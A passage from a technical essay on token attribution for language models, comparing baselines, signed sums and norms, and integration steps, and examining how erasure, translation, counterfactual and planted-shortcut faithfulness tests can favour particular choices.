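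Jiang and colleagues score each token by summing the signed entries of its attribution vector. To compare the image with the text, they add up the absolute token scores in each. These totals tend to be larger for the part with more tokens.

Diffusion language models, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, come closest to solving the problem, because their training makes heavily masked texts familiar. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, build on this with a diffusion model of 355 million parameters. Their baseline masks the prompt C but keeps the text X that the model has generated so far. They run the path through the activations of a chosen layer and sum each token's entries with their signs. If F measures how strongly the model favours a given answer, the token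 scores sᵢ satisfy

$$\sum_i s_i = F(X, C) - F(X, \varnothing)$$

The scores thus divide up the effect of adding the prompt, and a negative score marks a token that counts against the answer.

Signed sums also let us compare two answers by subtracting their scores. Suppose a prompt token has the attribution vector (2, 1) for the right answer and (−2, −1) for the wrong one. The sums are 3 and −3, and their difference of 6 is the token's attribution for the gap between the two answers. Both L2 norms are 2.24, so subtracting them gives zero and misses the token's effect on the gap.

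Aswal and Hudelot used this subtraction on logic puzzles in which a chain of facts leads to one of two answers. When the model answered correctly, positive scores were concentrated on the facts in the chain, well above chance. When it answered incorrectly, they were almost as concentrated there, which suggests the model found the right facts but used them badly. Aswal and Hudelot treat such findings as hypotheses to test by intervening in the model. They did not try another baseline or a norm, so the study leaves open whether the [MASK] baseline gives more faithful rankings.

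It is also possible to avoid a baseline embedding altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its average probability over everything that could have stood in one token's place. The model's own probabilities supply the weights:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})\, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

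For example, suppose that only "good" and "bad" could fill a position, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the response has a probability of 0.9 after "good" and 0.1 after "bad". The response's weighted average probability is therefore 0.58. If the prompt contains "good", that word's score is log(0.9/0.58) = 0.44, and if it contains "bad", the score is log(0.1/0.58) = −1.76.

This method compares the prompt with real tokens instead of an artificial vector. But a token that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt scores close to zero, even if the response depends heavily on its meaning. The exact sum also takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, and did not use an erasure benchmark to compare it with gradient methods.

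### How many integration steps do large models need?

Wang and Atanasova tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness error levelled off at around 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less steadily, so they gave it 1,000. That is more than the 300 or so that sufficed for the RoBERTa agency model, and far more than most other recent work uses:

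| | Baseline | Token score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Atanasova | End-of-text token | Absolute value | 500 or 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Zero vector | L2 norm | 20 |
| Aswal and Hudelot | Masked prompt | Signed sum | 12 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Padding, with the template kept | Signed sum | 8 |

Aswal and Hudelot state that the error with 12 steps is within their tolerance, but the detailed check they publish uses 200 and 1,000 steps. With 1,000 steps, the scores matched the change in output to within 0.8% at every layer and stage of generation they tested.

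Integration takes considerable computing time. For one short translation, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on a single graphics card. At that speed, a gradient norm takes about 0.1 seconds, and 500 sequential integration steps take about 48 seconds.

In encoders, extra steps reduced the error but rarely changed the ranking. The convergence test by Wang and Atanasova measures only the error, so it does not show whether rankings in larger models are equally stable. The additional computation also brought no clear benefit in their application. They gave each model the five highest-scoring words as hints for revising its written explanation of an answer, and counted how often the explanation failed to mention an inserted word that had changed the answer. After two rounds of revision, the failure rate was 36.8% with integrated gradients,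 36.6% with attention weights from the last layer, and 37.5% when the model itself listed the important words.

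## Can the faithfulness test itself favour one choice?

It can. An erasure test removes tokens in a certain order and replaces them with something else. Both the order and the replacement can help or hurt a norm or baseline for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Tests that avoid erasure have their own biases.

### Texts the model has never seen

Removing "dull", "acting" and "superb" from "the plot is dull but the acting is superb" leaves "the plot is but the is". A classifier trained on whole reviews has never processed anything like this. Because of this out-of-distribution problem, a change in its output may mean that it lost the evidence it relied on, or that it is reacting to a strange input.

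A fully masked text isolates the second effect. It contains no information except its length, so a model that can handle masks should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Madsen and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning. Pretraining masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas an erasure test can mask all of them, and fine-tuning may undo everything the model learned about the mask token.

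Some researchers retrain the model on texts without the top-scoring tokens. The model they test is then no longer the one the scores were computed for, and the pattern of missing tokens can reveal the correct label. Madsen and colleagues instead prepare the model for masks during fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the other texts. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on unmasked texts.

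They also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test consistently found no sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar only when the model had the new fine-tuning, and even then there were exceptions on a few datasets at 100% masking. The test may miss a difference, so this result does not prove that the texts were familiar. The method also cannot check a classifier already trained in the ordinary way, and it relies on a mask token, which most decoder-only models lack.

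### Does a wider spread make a better test?

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov argue that erasure metrics cannot properly distinguish attribution methods. The standard deviation across methods was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, against 0.25 for their translation test. They blame noise from unnatural texts for this.

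These three numbers are not directly comparable, because correlations and differences in probability have different scales. It is fairer to compare each metric's differences between methods with its variation between copies of the same model. In the translation test, most methods' correlations varied by less than 0.01 between copies, far less than the differences between methods. Comprehensiveness often varied by 0.01 to 0.03, about as much as the methods differed. The translation test therefore separates the methods reliably, unlike the erasure metrics in this experiment.

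A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Scores based on a word's rarity, for example, would be consistent across languages, because rare English words tend to have rare translations. Embedding length did well in the translation test without using the classifier's prediction either. The table shows where two such scores from Zaman and Belinkov, the L2 norm and the signed mean of each word's embedding, rank among the 13 methods when the other methods explain the top class's score:

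| | Correlation across languages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the embedding | 0.697 (2nd) | 0.311 (4th) | 0.321 (13th) |
| Signed mean of the embedding | 0.555 (7th) | 0.278 (13th) | 0.255 (2nd) |

In each test, one of these scores ranks in the top four. In multilingual BERT, the signed mean of the embedding had the best sufficiency, at 0.202 against 0.245 for the runner-up. These results are plausible, since embeddings may well help separate informative words from filler words. But a high rank in any of the three tests does not show that a score reflects the particular prediction. The comparison also includes no random scores, so we cannot tell how far above chance any method is on the erasure metrics.

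The translation test's formula may also favour norms. An English word with no match in the translation receives an empty sum, which is zero. Zero is the lowest possible score for a norm but falls somewhere in the middle of the ranking for a signed score. The unmatched words are often common function words, whose embeddings tend to be short, so their norm scores would be low in both languages.

Another weakness is the assumption that the model treats a sentence and its translation alike. Multilingual BERT classified 81% of the English examples correctly but only 70% of the Bulgarian ones, so it must have given different answers for at least 12% of the pairs. A faithful method may rightly give different scores for these pairs, yet the disagreement lowers its result on the test. Madsen and colleagues add that a model may pick up different misleading patterns in each language. For Thai, Swahili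 and Urdu, which the models handled worse, the average correlation across methods was 0.14 to 0.27, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages. The lower correlations may reflect the models' behaviour more than the quality of the attributions.

### When the test inserts the baseline

Integrated gradients with baseline b splits the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on b into attributions. An erasure test that replaces tokens with b measures parts of the same difference. Once the test has replaced every token, the total drop in output equals the sum of the attributions, by completeness.

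This overlap does not always help. In a linear model, using another baseline for all tokens shifts every signed score by the same amount, so the order of removal stays the same. In a nonlinear model, the order can change. Take the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients ranks x₁ first, with scores of 1 and 0. With a baseline of 4, it ranks x₂ first, with scores of −3 and 0. Removing the top-ranked variable changes the output as follows:

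| | Drop when the test inserts 0 | Drop when the test inserts 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0 (removes x₁) | 1 | −2 |
| Baseline 4 (removes x₂) | 1 | 0 |

The baseline of 4 does better when the test inserts 4, but the two baselines tie when it inserts 0. The scores are the same in both columns, so the baseline of 4 leads only because the replacement value matches it.

In Liu and colleagues' main benchmark for decoder-only models, tokens are replaced with zero vectors, which are also the baseline for their integrated gradients. They repeated the benchmark with padding embeddings instead, keeping the padded positions visible to the model. The table gives the results on LAMBADA, with zeros first and padding second. More negative values are better.

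| | Random | Integrated gradients | L2 norm of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26, −0.41 | −1.19, −1.36 | −1.30, −1.63 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23, −0.34 | −0.69, −0.77 | −1.16, −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35, −0.51 | −1.71, −2.06 | −1.68, −2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29, −0.54 | −1.39, −1.80 | −1.34, −1.73 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42, −0.63 | −0.69, −0.81 | −1.64, −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29, −0.25 | −1.50, −0.51 | −1.78, −0.51 |

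When the test stopped using integrated gradients' baseline of zeros, the method fell further behind the gradient norm in Llama, also on the translation data, as one would expect if the zeros had helped it. In Qwen, however, its small lead over the norm grew on both datasets. Qwen is an awkward case because its padding token also marks the end of a text, and Liu and colleagues otherwise avoid such markers as replacements.

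The Gemma results are more troubling for erasure tests in general. The attribution scores do not depend on the replacement, so both versions of the test removed the same tokens from the same texts. Yet switching the replacement from zeros to padding shrank the gradient norm's value in Gemma-3 4B from −1.78 to −0.51, so most of the original effect depended on using zeros. In Gemma-3 1B, the same switch shrank the gap between the gradient norm and integrated gradients from almost 1 to 0.01, so the poor result for integrated gradients there is specific to the zero replacement.

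Liu and colleagues point out that one of their own methods is still best or joint best in all 12 settings. In Gemma-3 1B, though, it leads the other gradient methods by at most 0.02, about the size of the standard errors. Their integrated gradients scores are L2 norms, which no longer add up to the change in output. A signed sum might benefit more from a test that inserts the baseline used to compute it.

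### Ranking by sign or by size

The order of removal also matters. Suppose a linear classifier reads "clumsy plot superb acting" and its logit for "positive" is the sum of the four tokens' contributions:

| | Attribution vector | Signed sum | Absolute value of the sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| plot | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| superb | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.24 |
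| acting | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logit is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Ranking by signed sum removes "superb" and "acting" first. The logit falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.76. Ranking by the absolute value of the sum removes "superb" and "clumsy". Their effects partly cancel, so the probability falls only to 0.73 and comprehensiveness is 0.15.

The signed sums describe the model perfectly in both cases, but changing only the sorting rule reduced the result by four-fifths. Ranking by the L2 norm also removes "superb" and "clumsy", under either rule, because a norm is never negative. The sum therefore beats the norm by 0.61 here if a study ranks by signed value, but the two tie if it ranks by absolute value.

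The same effect appears in Madsen and colleagues' masking test, where higher values mean a larger loss of performance than under random masking. Leave-one-out scores a token by masking it and measuring the change in output, and beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage.

| | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
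| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On SST2, taking absolute values lowers leave-one-out's faithfulness by 35 points, although each token's score still comes from masking that token. The four unsigned methods are within 5 points of one another, so the gradient norm is almost level with absolute integrated gradients, though far behind the signed version. Madsen and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether comparing signed and unsigned scores is fair.

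Masking every word would reduce a two-class model to guessing. A signed ranking can lower performance further by masking only the words that support the right answer, which makes the model confident in the wrong one. Whether this advantage is unfair depends on whether the user needs to know the direction of each word's effect.

Leave-one-out and beam search also benefit from the overlap described above, because they compute their scores by masking tokens and the test masks tokens too. Beam search optimises the test result directly, so it is unsurprising that it ranked first. Integrated gradients did not have this advantage, because it used a zero baseline while the test replaced tokens with [MASK].

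The near-identical results for the L1 and L2 norms fit the earlier findings in BERT, but these norms are not the usual ones. Madsen and colleagues represent each token by a vector with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 for the actual word and 0 elsewhere. If g is the ordinary gradient and eᵥ is the embedding of word v, the gradient for that word's entry is eᵥ · g, and the L2 norm becomes

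$$\sqrt{\sum_{v} (e_v \cdot g)^2}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary instead of over the embedding dimensions. The norm is large when the gradient has a large dot product with many word embeddings, so it measures sensitivity mainly in directions where real words differ.

### Replacing words with other words

A test can also keep the text natural by filling the gaps with new words. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three language models as editors. They masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and asked an editor to fill the gaps so that the text fitted the second choice of label of the model being tested. If that model's answer didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. An attribution method does better if fewer tokens have to be masked to change the answer.

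They tested two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned for each dataset and one general instruction-tuned model. A text counted as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. On SST2, across three attribution methods, the shares of such texts were:

| Change to the top-scoring tokens | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Editors write new words | 1–11% | 0–2% |
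| Deleting the tokens | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Hiding the tokens from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Inserting a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Inserting an unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, but the rankings from the other replacements agreed poorly. The result of an ordinary erasure test on such a model may therefore depend on how the test removes tokens. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings.

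The fine-tuned model's low rates may reflect a poorer ability to detect unusual text rather than the resilience to damaged text that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh infer. They measure how unusual a text is by the model's own probabilities, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual style. A review full of mask tokens is equally unnatural for both models. The agreement between rankings is better evidence that the damaged text did little harm to the test.

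The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, which I averaged over the three editors. Lower is better, and a text whose label never changed counts as 50%.

| | Fine-tuned: SST2, IMDB, AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST2, IMDB, AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5, 30.6, 44.0 | 41.2, 42.8, 44.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.9, 31.3, 43.6 | 41.4, 42.8, 44.5 |
| Gradient × input (dot product) | 41.0, 36.3, 43.3 | 43.2, 41.6, 43.4 |
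| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 45.1, 43.4, 44.8 | 44.7, 43.5, 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0, 43.2, 44.7 | 44.6, 45.8, 43.1 |

The two norms perform almost equally everywhere. In the fine-tuned model, they clearly beat the dot product on the two sentiment datasets. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, every gradient method performs close to random. In the instruction-tuned model, the differences are small and the dot product leads on IMDB.

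However, using natural text does not make this test neutral. An editor can write anything into a gap, so gaps are most useful where changing the word could change the output a lot. A gradient norm roughly measures how large that change could be. The dot product estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, which the editors never do. The design of the test may therefore explain part of the norms' lead.

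The result for integrated gradients provides little evidence about the zero baseline. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps. They also rescaled the attributions for the two competing labels to the same length before subtracting one from the other, which breaks completeness.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Ordinary erasure metrics use only the order of the scores, while soft versions also use their size. Soft metrics keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise set it to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this rewards scores with a high average. With a Llama model on IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words per text, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then had better soft sufficiency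 (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better in this version), apparently because they left the model more of the text.

This can affect the choice of norm even when the rankings are the same. Suppose three tokens have scaled L2 norms of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order is unchanged, but the expected number of tokens kept falls from 1.5 to 1.07. A soft test that doesn't control for this number could therefore give the norm a better score than its square.

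Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score sᵢ in a text of m tokens to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The correction makes the norm and its square exactly equivalent, because halving α cancels the squaring.

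With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both models, 0.427 in Llama and 0.365 in Mistral. Gradient × input averaged 0.504 and 0.467, and integrated gradients averaged 0.504 and 0.458. The comprehensiveness results are less clear. In Mistral, random scores and integrated gradients tied at 0.499, ahead of gradient × input at 0.493. In Llama, gradient × input beat random scores on average (0.878 against 0.779), but more than half of that lead came from one of the five datasets, and it did slightly worse than random on both sentiment datasets.

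Fixing the amount of text removes one bias but not the out-of-distribution problem, since the test still replaces embeddings with zeros. Those zeros may also favour a zero baseline. Huang and Chan used 16 steps for integrated gradients and Inseq's default settings for the other gradient methods. They did not compare ways of aggregating the attribution vector, so their results give no reason to prefer one norm over another.

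### What planted shortcuts can and cannot settle

Planted shortcuts avoid most of these problems. The classifier has seen similar texts in training. The test removes nothing, so no choice of replacement can favour a baseline. The planted tokens are known to be the right answer because the classifier fails without them.

The sorting rule still matters. Under the single-token rule, the only decisive token supports the label, so discarding signs does not hurt a norm's result, but a signed score fails if it gives that token the wrong sign. Under the ordered-pair rule, a signed score can do badly even when its signs are right. If "#0" comes before "#1", the label follows "#0", and "#1" may push the model towards the other label. A faithful signed score would then rank "#1" near the bottom, but the test requires both tokens to be at the top.

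The planted tokens are also new to the vocabulary, and a new token normally starts with a small random embedding. Unless training lengthens it, scores that multiply the gradient by the embedding may do worse on these tokens than they would on ordinary words. Comparing the lengths of the planted and ordinary embeddings would show whether this happened.

The main limit of testing with planted tokens is that one or two tokens completely determine the label. In an ordinary review, ten words may each shift the output a little, or a negation may reverse a whole phrase. Precision on planted tokens measures whether a method finds a decisive word, but not whether it divides credit sensibly among many weak ones. Madsen and colleagues also object that the results apply to models trained on partly artificial data. Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a method that finds "#0" in one classifier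 may still miss what matters in another.

Planted shortcuts are therefore most informative about the task they resemble, finding a single suspicious word during debugging. If an attribution method fails there, and the sorting rule didn't cause the failure, that is strong evidence against the method. Success is much weaker evidence that the method explains ordinary predictions well.
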